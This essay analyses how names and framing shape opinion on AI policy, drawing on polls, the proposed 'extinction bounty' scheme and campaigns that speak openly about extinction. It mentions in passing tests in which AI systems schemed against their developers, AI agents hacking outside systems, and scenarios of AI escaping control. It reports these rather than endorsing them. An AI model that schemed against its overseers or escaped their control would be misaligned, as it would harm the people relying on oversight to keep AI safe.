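Bartels was less hopeful about the effect of information, because people who knew more about politics were no less likely to want the estate tax repealed. This doesn't directly contradict Schoenberg and Westfall, because they told people who pays the tax, and someone can follow politics closely without knowing that.

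Opinion on the estate tax also depended on which alternatives people were offered. *Public Opinion and the Push to Repeal the Estate Tax* (Birney, Graetz and Shapiro, 2006) found apparently overwhelming support for repeal when pollsters presented it as a matter of fairness, but majorities preferred reforming the tax when pollsters presented repeal as a matter of priorities. A politician who saw only the fairness polls would have thought it dangerous to defend the tax, but might have proposed a higher threshold after seeing the others.

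### Different words for AI

The first large test of wording in AI policy found no detectable effect. In a survey for the research organisation GovAI, published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" need careful management, with the term chosen at random. About 82% agreed, and the differences between the three versions were small enough to be due to chance.

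People apparently distinguished between AI and robots but wanted careful management of both. In another part of the survey, respondents said which technologies use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". The term affected their answers for nine of the ten technologies, including driverless cars and Google Translate.

But many respondents may not have thought hard about any of it. The survey also varied whether a question about AI creating or destroying jobs concerned the next 10, 20 or 50 years, and this made no detectable difference either, even though it changes the meaning of the question a great deal. The survey also predates ChatGPT by years, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

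Critics worry that anthropomorphic language, which describes AI systems as if they were human, makes people overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these readers got a version with anthropomorphic language, and half got the same articles without it. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

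Participants answered questions before and after reading, on subjects such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

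A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, including a warning that its capabilities might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the articles changed views of AI's effect on society than if they didn't. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37.

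The result for safety testing is weaker than this ratio suggests. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and the researchers had no comparison group for the alarming articles, so some of the shift in answers may come from the change in questions. The result on society doesn't have this problem. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles made people more worried about losing control of AI, although 97 people may have been too few to tell.

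Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This fits the sceptical view, but "extinction" is a matter of substance as well as style. The experiment did not measure support for any policy. Hou and colleagues also note that an effect too small for them to detect could still matter if people encountered the language repeatedly or if it reached a very large audience.

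### How the alternative changes a majority

The best recent evidence on alternatives comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports how 1,007 likely US voters, surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026, answered eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Five questions asked voters to choose between two approaches. The other three each described one proposal, gave an argument for and against it, and asked whether voters supported or opposed it.

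| Oversight option | Alternative | Chose oversight | Chose alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, similar to that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
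| Formal review before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

Oversight won every time, by at least five to two, which is good evidence that the majority doesn't depend on one favorable phrase. But the 19-point range doesn't measure the effect of wording, because the questions propose different policies. The full text in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the 71% item would require companies to test their own systems, while the 59% item would have government experts do the testing. The questions also present different arguments for and against. The Institute says it used split samples for some topics, but the published results give no separate sample sizes for these items, so readers can't tell whether different people answered them.

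Voters' support for a ban depended on the alternative they were offered. The ban would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proved that it would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each cite an accurate figure that favors their side.

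The 42-point gap is almost as large as the one between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", though the pollster renamed nothing. Someone who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would give exactly these answers without being inconsistent. We therefore learn little from a voter's answer about a ban unless we know what she expects to happen without one.

Even more voters in the same survey supported a similar idea when it was presented without an alternative, with 82% agreeing that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The threshold differs from the one in the ban, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys. Still, it would be a mistake to read the 82% as support for a prohibition that only 21% chose over standards.

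The same pattern appeared for local data centres. The survey described a ban on new data centres in the voter's community in identical words each time, but the alternative varied. The ban was chosen by 57% of voters when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific regulation, but by 38% when it was data centres with AI guardrails, which 47% chose. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, and could also include retraining for workers. They would not make a data centre quieter or reduce its water use, so the drop in support for the ban suggests that some of the opposition was about AI or the companies building it.

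These numbers warrant caution. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample and larger for each party. The AI Policy Institute also has a position of its own. *New Polling* (2026), a release headlined with the claim that voters want AI guardrails, lists educating policymakers and the public among the institute's purposes. Its press release on the data-centre question, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), claims "majority support" for a facility with guardrails. A majority did favour such a facility over one without guardrails, but 47% favoured it over a ban.

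The name may also have helped in the survey. The question described what the report calls "mandatory standards" as "regulatory guardrails", opposite an option labelled "ban". "Guardrails" suggests a sensible, inexpensive safety measure that few people would oppose. The 42-point gap must come mainly from the change of alternative, but some of the 66% who chose guardrails over a ban may have been responding to the more appealing word. A split ballot that also described the same duties as "restrictions" could show how much the word contributed.

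Party made little difference to most of these answers. For example, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review before release. Respondents were told that White House officials were considering the review, and most Democrats still supported it, even though 94% of Democrats disapproved of President Trump. The experiments on polarization suggest that voters would pay more attention to the party and less to the proposal if party leaders took clearly opposed positions.

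### When a few points are enough

Names can still matter when their average effect is small. A three-point effect is unimportant when 72% of people already want to repeal a tax, but it can decide a ballot measure that would otherwise get 49%. An average can also hide large effects on particular groups. The name "carbon tax" put off Republicans far more than Democrats, which matters to a sponsor who needs two more Republican votes.

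The reply is strongest for proposals that few people have heard of. A voter who comes across the shutdown bill in a headline doesn't have the parties and arguments that Swiss voters had to guide them during a referendum campaign. Journalists also repeat a bill's name whenever they mention the bill, which gives the name an advantage over an ordinary argument. The decay that Chong and Druckman found would matter less if every news story reminded readers of the name.

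None of these experiments tested legislators, either. A senator may avoid a bill because she expects its name to look bad in an attack advertisement, even if the name would sway few voters. The Policy Analysis Market lasted one day after critics called it a betting parlour, so its designers had no time to offer a competing frame.

For the shutdown bill, though, the more likely danger is a bad name. In the June survey, 86% of voters, including 83% of Republicans, agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The question included no costs, so support would probably be lower once opponents made their case. But with support starting that high, even the best title could add only a few points, while one that made the bill sound extreme or partisan could lose many more.

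## The word "bounty" and the proposal for extinction bounties

One proposal in AI policy has a name that could do this kind of harm, although its author chose the name partly to help it pass. An "extinction bounty" would pay people for evidence against anyone doing research that the law treats as a threat to human survival. The idea comes from Robin Hanson's plan to reform all of criminal law. Hanson also helped design the Policy Analysis Market.

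### Fines, insurers and bounty hunters

*Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (Hanson, 2018) proposes that private parties detect, prosecute and punish crimes. The state would still decide what counts as a crime, and judges would still decide who is guilty.

The punishment for nearly every crime would be a fine. *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (Hanson, 2019) suggests setting it at the harm done by one more crime of that type, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the costs of enforcement. If a burglary does $10,000 of harm and half of burglars get caught, the fine would be $20,000 plus enforcement costs, so burglars on average pay for the harm they do.

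Many burglars couldn't pay that, so Hanson would require everyone to carry insurance against their own crimes, as drivers do against accidents. The policy would have to cover at least a few million dollars. An insurer that must pay its clients' fines has a reason to keep them from committing crimes, and might charge less to someone who accepts a curfew or agrees in advance to go to prison if convicted.

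Bounty hunters would replace the police and prosecutors. A hunter would gather evidence at her own expense, take the case to court, and collect a cash bounty if she won. Hunters could also earn bounties by exposing each other's crimes, which Hanson thinks would keep them from covering for each other as police officers do. He calls the system a fine-insured bounty.

The website Extinction Bounties, whose author uses a pseudonym, proposes this system only for technologies that might end civilization. Its two-minute pitch proposes huge fines for activities such as training a new frontier AI model, meaning one more capable than any before it, or trying to develop a superbug in a laboratory. Anyone in the world could earn the bounty by providing evidence that led to a conviction. Software engineers could buy insurance against false accusations of advancing unsafe AI.

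The new scheme differs from Hanson's in other ways too. *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* leans towards leaving insurance voluntary, because most people would never come near the prohibited research, and towards jailing offenders who can't pay. But the argument for the scheme elsewhere on the site relies on insurers to guarantee that even a bankrupt lab's fine gets paid, which voluntary insurance can't do.

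Hanson's formula also stops being useful when the harm is extinction. *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values a life at $10 million and multiplies by 8.2 billion people, so an activity with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone does $82 billion of expected harm, even without counting future generations. The paper treats this as far too much to charge a person or even a company, and suggests that a fine of around $1 million would be enough to make talented people choose other careers. Repeat convictions could raise the fine to $1 million per person per day.

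### The author's reasons for the name

The author argues for the new name by first claiming that Hanson's system is too powerful for everyday life. People want some slack in how minor laws are enforced, such as a police officer letting a jaywalker off with a warning, but not when the offence could end civilization. The author would therefore reserve the system, a "sledgehammer", for those cases. Hanson disagrees about the slack, and sees it as an advantage of his plan that nobody could quietly ignore jaywalking.

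The author is probably right about what most people want, but doesn't stick to the principle. The site introduces the mechanism with a story about littering, and another of its essays applies it to a small drug ring. *Next Steps* recommends pilot programmes in more controlled settings before anyone tries the system on AI. The name "extinction bounty" would hardly suit a city's pilot scheme against littering, so the first real law of this kind would need a different one.

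A grave danger also justifies harsh enforcement only if the law can identify what is dangerous. A wrongly convicted AI researcher could lose her house and career, far more than a wrongly convicted jaywalker would lose. *The Catches* concedes that massive fines and poorly defined violations could scare researchers away from useful work, including AI safety research.

The author's political argument is that "nobody wants global extinction" and no lobby promotes it. Countries that disagree about drugs or blasphemy could therefore all adopt the scheme without changing the rest of their criminal law.

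Other pages on the site seem to contradict this. *Background Assumptions about Frontier AI Development* says that many people sincerely see a moral imperative to end humanity and create AI, and *Modern Proponents of Anti-Humanity Thought* collects public statements of this view. In one, Michael Levin wrote that he could hope for no better outcome than to be supplanted by "highly intelligent, motivated, creative agents". But hoping for worthy successors is different from wanting everyone killed, and a few essays don't show that a lobby exists, so the political argument could still hold.

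A bigger problem is that the law would prohibit more than extinction. According to *The Goal*, it would allow today's AI models, but training a more powerful one would probably incur the fine. AI companies, their investors and many of their customers want more powerful models, and they can sincerely oppose extinction while denying that the next model risks it. Many voters may side with them, since only 27% in the poll described earlier thought extinction from AI likely.

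In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, most voters chose a similar ban over no regulation, but most chose mandatory standards over the ban. The prospects of extinction bounties probably depend more on whether the alternative is no regulation or mandatory standards than on either word in the name.

The author's last reason for the name, under the heading "Containment by Design", begins with "the brand matters". The author seems to think a name about extinction would help stop governments from extending the system to ordinary crimes. It might help a little, since a legislator who tried to add tax evasion to an Extinction Bounty Act would invite ridicule.

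But the law's scope would depend much more on its definitions than on its name. A short list of prohibited activities would keep the scope narrow under any name. The author, however, thinks the details of what is forbidden "can, and probably should, be left a little fuzzy". Under a fuzzy definition, the name could even widen the scope, because a bounty hunter could argue that almost any powerful technology might lead to extinction, and few politicians would want to seem unconcerned about that.

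The name is also ambiguous. A bounty on wolves pays people to kill wolves, so an extinction bounty could sound like a reward for causing extinction. The author sometimes uses the phrase to mean the fine instead, as in the question about people who "cannot pay an extinction bounty". Few people would go on believing that a government wanted to reward extinction. But an opponent could get a laugh just by reading out the name, without having to invent a label as the senators who attacked the Policy Analysis Market did with "betting parlor".

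### What "bounty" brings to mind

Many Americans will have heard the word "bounty" in arguments about the 2021 Texas law that effectively banned abortion after six weeks of pregnancy. *Are S.B. 8's Fines Criminal?* explains that the law barred officials from enforcing the ban and let private individuals sue anyone who performed or assisted an abortion. A successful plaintiff could receive $10,000.

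The law's official name was the Heartbeat Act, but critics talked about bounties. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a dissent that Texas had "deputized the state's citizens as bounty hunters", as quoted in Civic Register's *Texas Abortion Ban Turns Citizens Into 'Bounty Hunters'* (2021). The label has stuck to this kind of law. Current Affairs' *Texas Turns Men, Women, and Children into Bounty Hunters* applies it to a later Texas law that lets private parties sue doctors who mail abortion pills into the state.

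Monmouth University (2021) polled 802 American adults about the Heartbeat Act that September and found that 70% disapproved of leaving enforcement to private lawsuits instead of government prosecutors, while 81% disapproved of giving successful plaintiffs $10,000. PBS NewsHour's *Most Americans oppose abortion laws that let private citizens sue* (2021) reported another national poll from that month, in which 74% opposed letting private citizens sue.

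Many of these people must have been objecting to the abortion ban itself, but that can't explain all of the opposition. In the Monmouth poll, 39% agreed with the Supreme Court's decision to let the law take effect, while only 14% approved of the payments, so at least a quarter of the public agreed with the decision but did not approve of the payments. Republicans favored private enforcement by 46% to 41%, but 67% of them disapproved of the payments.

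None of Monmouth's questions used the word "bounty". Some respondents had surely heard it in the news, but the poll shows that payments to private enforcers can be very unpopular when the pollster describes them neutrally. In a focus group reported in The Bulwark's *The Texas Abortion Law Is Only Unpopular If Voters Understand It*, ten people heard a description that called the money a "$10,000 incentive", and none of them was comfortable with this way of enforcing the law. So calling an extinction bounty a "reward" might not help much if people dislike what it does.

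An extinction bounty might still be more popular than the Texas payments, because its main targets would be companies that develop AI, not somebody who drove a friend to a clinic. But it would also expose individual employees to ruinous fines, and the author hopes that they would stop trusting each other (one heading in *The Goal* is "No One to Trust"). So the image of the bounty hunter fits the proposal fairly well.

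"Whistleblower" suggests a more sympathetic figure, usually an insider who takes a personal risk to expose wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has used both words. In 1989, it began a bounty programme for tips about insider trading. By 2010, the programme had paid $159,537 to five people, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (2010). That year, Congress created a new scheme, which the SEC calls the *Whistleblower Award Program*. According to Extinction Bounties' *The Gist*, the new scheme has paid almost $2 billion to nearly 400 insiders since 2011. The average payment rose from about $32,000 to about $5 million.

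The programme's design changed along with its name, so the new name is not the only possible explanation for its success. The old programme covered only insider trading, capped the bounty at 10% of the penalty, and left the SEC free to pay nothing, whereas the new one covers violations of securities law in general. The inspector general found that the old programme's existence was "practically unknown", so its name is unlikely to have put many people off. The word "bounty" also stayed in use after the change, for example in the title of the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide to the new rules, *The New Bounty Hunters*.

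In software, "bounty" has a good reputation. Companies offer "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws in their products. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* reports that these schemes are increasingly popular and attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, and it recommends trying something similar for flaws in AI systems. But companies choose to offer bug bounties, and nobody is punished when a hunter succeeds, so people who like them might not like a scheme in which the hunter's success bankrupts somebody.

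Some policy experts do use "bounty" for rewards that lead to punishment. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy institute, has proposed that the government pay bounties to people who report research fraud. The proposal describes these people much like whistleblowers, as students and junior scientists who need courage to come forward. The word may therefore hurt a proposal less when the audience can picture a sympathetic person collecting the money.

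Hanson has tried gentler language. *Who Vouches For You?* presents his plan as a revival of the old custom of locals vouching for strangers, and it calls the insurer a "voucher". Commenters attacked it anyway, and one passed on a comparison to *The Purge*, a film in which all crime is legal for one night a year. This is weak evidence about names, because only a few people commented and the text still mentioned bounty hunters. The text also suggested that people could lower their premiums by agreeing to torture or exile if caught, which would be hard to make attractive however it was worded.

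*Next Steps*, by the same author as Extinction Bounties, observes that people respond well to stories of insiders who expose fraud or danger, and says that the scheme also needs "a human face". "Whistleblower reward" would evoke that kind of story better than "bounty" does.

### How to test the name

Nobody appears to have tested the name "extinction bounty" in a poll or an experiment. The Texas polls can't fill the gap, because they concern a different law and didn't vary the wording. A split-ballot experiment could, by giving four random groups the same description of the scheme under different names:

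| | "Bounty" | "Whistleblower reward" |
|---|---|---|
| "Extinction" | Extinction bounty | Extinction whistleblower reward |
| "Catastrophe" | Catastrophe bounty | Catastrophe whistleblower reward |

The description would have to be specific, or people would fill in the details from the name. It could explain that the law would impose a $1 million fine on anyone who trains an AI system more powerful than today's, and give part of the fine to whoever supplied the evidence. It should also explain that outsiders as well as employees could claim the money, because "whistleblower" suggests an employee. The rest of the text should avoid the words being tested. Respondents would then say whether they supported the law.

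It would also be sensible not to say who supports the scheme. *Off to the Courts?* (2018), a study of attitudes to enforcement by government agencies and by private lawsuits, randomly varied what people read about enforcement in five policy areas. It named no politicians or interest groups, since people often use these as shortcuts when forming opinions.

This design can measure the effect of each word separately. To find the main effect of "bounty", the researchers would compare everyone who read "bounty" with everyone who read "whistleblower reward", whichever word came before it. The number of people needed on each side is approximately

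n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here p is the baseline level of support and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. With 50% support and a difference of 5 points,

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

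The experiment would therefore need about 3,140 people. The same sample can be used to measure the main effect of "extinction" against "catastrophe", because each person reads one word from each pair.

The two words might also affect each other. Suppose "bounty" lowers support by 8 points after "extinction" but by only 3 points after "catastrophe". The 5-point difference is the interaction. Its margin of error is twice that of a main effect, because each drop is estimated from only half of the sample and subtracting one uncertain number from another adds uncertainty. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many people, or about 12,560.

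Detecting a 2-point main effect would take about 19,600 people, while an ordinary poll of 1,000 could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more. If a poll of that size found no difference between the names, an advocate couldn't conclude that the choice of name doesn't matter.

Even a very large experiment of this kind would not show how often people misunderstand the name, because every respondent would read an explanation. Many voters would see the name in a headline without one, so a separate group should see only the name and say who they think would get paid, and for what. About 400 people for each name would be enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share who think it rewards causing extinction.

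Studying legislators would require a different method, because the US Congress has only 535 members, too few for this experiment even if they all took part. Interviews with their staff might show whether a senator who liked the mechanism would be willing to introduce it as the Extinction Bounty Act.

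## The case for saying "extinction" openly

*Extinction Bounties* uses the word "extinction" partly as a brand. Others use it because they think it describes most plainly what AI might do, and they think advocates who avoid it are making a mistake. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose staff have drafted a treaty against superintelligence. ControlAI, another non-profit, has used the word with lawmakers in Britain and elsewhere.

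Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should say what they believe about AI "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. Listeners are good at picking up social cues, so an advocate who mentions extinction as if it were embarrassing teaches them to find it embarrassing. He also thinks advocates have little to be embarrassed about, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have voiced the same fear.

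He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, which you can do politely. He would be happy for an advocate to tell a senator that they can work together on other things without agreeing about extinction.

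His criticism applies to people who worry about one danger and talk about another because it seems more palatable. Some people in Washington do worry most about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, and they are being candid when they say so. But suppose the senator with the shutdown bill talks only about hospitals, and a reporter then finds emails in which she says that AI will probably kill everyone. Colleagues who backed the bill for the sake of hospitals might feel misled, even though she only left something out and never lied. Drawing on her work at ControlAI, García Martínez similarly warns in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that an advocate who changes her message to please each party will lose their trust when they notice the inconsistency.

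### Giving a reason as large as the policy

A drastic policy looks unreasonable if its supporters give only a modest reason for it, and the MIRI treaty is very drastic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ computational operations, less than the developers of some well-known 2025 models used. It would also ban keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility, and make some kinds of AI research illegal.

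Such a treaty would be absurd as a response to deepfakes. Scher and colleagues write that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, and that humanity could probably survive most of the other large-scale risks from AI. Their argument depends on extinction, which they say many experts consider about 10% likely. A 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 820 million expected deaths. A reader who thinks 10% is far too high can still see why somebody who believes it would want the treaty.

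Scher and colleagues add that a halt would also help against mass unemployment and the misuse of AI, so people who don't fear extinction might support it too. But those problems have less drastic remedies, which critics would soon point out.

The American bill to ban superintelligence also needs a big reason. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for violators and justify this by comparison with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison persuades only people who already think superintelligence is about as dangerous as a nuclear bomb. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill stated the reason plainly, calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

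Soares also thinks soft language lets listeners agree to too little. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

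One of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice was wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares concluded the opposite. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz opposed AI regulation for fear of losing a race with China, and that J.D. Vance thought regulation would protect big companies from new competitors. Both were treating AI as an ordinary industry. Soares thinks the bill encouraged this, because people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports, and listeners can tell when a stated reason doesn't fit a proposal.

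Soares admits that the veto fits both interpretations. A commenter on his essay asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had no strong view on whether his version would have passed. As far as he could remember, he had expected it to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate.

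That answer makes his position more plausible but less useful to some politicians. Talking about extinction may widen the range of policies people will discuss, which matters if you think the modest ones won't work. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, two thirds of voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban, so an advocate who thinks standards would fail has to tell them why. A senator who believes her modest bill would do some good, and has one chance to pass it, has less reason to take his advice.

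### How politicians have responded

ControlAI has tested the word "extinction" on more politicians than anyone else. Its British campaign statement begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

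When ControlAI first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes feared they were right. But *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, her account of the campaign up to May 2025, reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met had backed the statement. It had over 100 supporters by February 2026 and 125 by 5 May, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of those 125, 93 were at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

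So the MPs and staffers were wrong, and the word "extinction" does not by itself stop legislators from signing a statement. The signatures are the best available evidence of how legislators react to the word. But they don't show that the word helped, because ControlAI never offered a random half of the lawmakers a statement without it. A version about losing control of AI might have attracted 200 signatures, or only 60.

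The campaign's success rate is also hard to interpret. Of the politicians ControlAI met who hadn't already signed, about 48.5% signed after the meeting, but politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. Outsiders can count the names that ControlAI publishes, but they can't check how many people it met or what happened in the meetings.

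lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, needed about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, while ControlAI won its 125 in 16 months with about three staff working on Parliament. The co-authors disclose that they belong to a group founded by some of ControlAI's staff. The campaigns also asked for different things in different decades, and a team that follows up relentlessly might do well with many messages. García Martínez gives some other reasons for the growth. Once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began to introduce her to colleagues, and scandals over sexualised deepfakes had made Parliament more worried about AI in general.

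Politicians who signed also didn't have to say themselves that AI might kill everyone, only that eminent people had said so. García Martínez recommends this approach. If she opens a meeting with "AI poses an extinction risk", the lawmaker asks how, and a policy adviser from an unknown charity has little authority to answer. She prefers to hand over the 2023 statement and let the lawmaker read the list of signatories. Her results are therefore better evidence for quoting experts on extinction than for asserting the risk yourself.

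The statement also asks for much less than the prohibition on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. By Soares's reasoning, this risks letting people agree to too little. García Martínez says that ControlAI moved on to prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the issue, and many of them have followed. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban in September 2026. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

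ControlAI campaigns on extinction, but the bill it drafted uses a definition based on security. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the definition covers systems that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom by making its authorities ineffective. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the bill, told Parliament that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI apparently thought the language of security would suit a statute better than the language of extinction.

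The warnings of September 2026 gave some idea of how American politicians respond when insiders speak bluntly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that within days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) adds that Cruz, whom Soares had quoted as an opponent of regulation, was now pointing to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

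But the warnings came soon after AI agents had hacked outside systems, so their effect can't be attributed to the language alone. Republican leaders in the House showed no sign of urgency, and President Trump said he wasn't concerned. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still favoured a special committee on AI.

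Coxon's sacrifice may have mattered as much as his choice of words. Some British parliamentarians suspect AI executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment, and García Martínez answers them by pointing to employees who gave up millions of dollars to speak out. People are more convincing when they give something up to speak openly, so a campaigner whose job is to warn about extinction can't expect the same reception.

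Soares offers the endorsements of his book as further evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national-security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a remarkable result for a book with that title, though the sample is tiny. Most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, including some who praised the book in private, which suggests that a politician can accept the argument and still not want to be publicly associated with it.

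### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares presented the book's argument to about 180 people at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report what attendees thought before and after. They could match the answers of 89 people.

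The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed with the 2023 statement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all. The less people had heard about the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

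| Had heard or read about the risk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with the rest. People who had read a great deal may have moved less because they had already taken the arguments into account, or because they knew better replies to them. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

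The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the global-priority statement. A general audience might be less sympathetic to the same talk, or its estimates might rise more because they start lower.

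The survey also had no control group, and Soares, who gave the talk, co-authored the study. Some people may have given higher numbers the second time because they guessed what he hoped to see, though the answers were anonymous. A control group could have answered the questions before and after an unrelated lecture. To test the effect of candour, a third group would have to hear Soares make a softer case, for instance about bioweapons, and all the groups would have to say which policies they supported. As it stands, the survey suggests that a blunt talk doesn't drive a friendly audience away and can quickly persuade newcomers.

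In a similar but older study, from 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people news articles or videos about AI and extinction. The group's *Paper Summary* reports that their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This study also had no control group, and it measured the change immediately. But its participants came from a paid survey platform, so they hadn't sought out the subject, unlike the Harvard audience.

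### Science fiction, overstatement and failed forecasts

Many people who hear that AI could kill everyone think of films about killer robots. García Martínez agrees that a scenario such as an AI escaping its developers' control can seem abrupt to lawmakers if no one has explained how it might happen. One parliamentary staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Her solution is to first explain that developers train AI systems without programming their behaviour line by line, and to describe tests in which systems have schemed against their developers.

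Vaguer language may not help with this. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon. A commenter on Soares's essay complained that the scenario's forecasters often say only that AI might "move against humans" when they discuss it in interviews and elsewhere. Listeners then have to imagine the rest, and may well imagine a robot army.

Another objection is that "extinction" overstates what anyone knows. It is strongest against the flat prediction in the book's title. The researchers' median estimate of 5% doesn't come close to justifying that prediction, though it is much too high to dismiss the danger. But people can follow Soares's principle without repeating the title. One commenter who rejected the title agreed with him that people should state their concerns without shame, and suggested saying that there is a real threat to humanity's existence and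 that society should do more about it.

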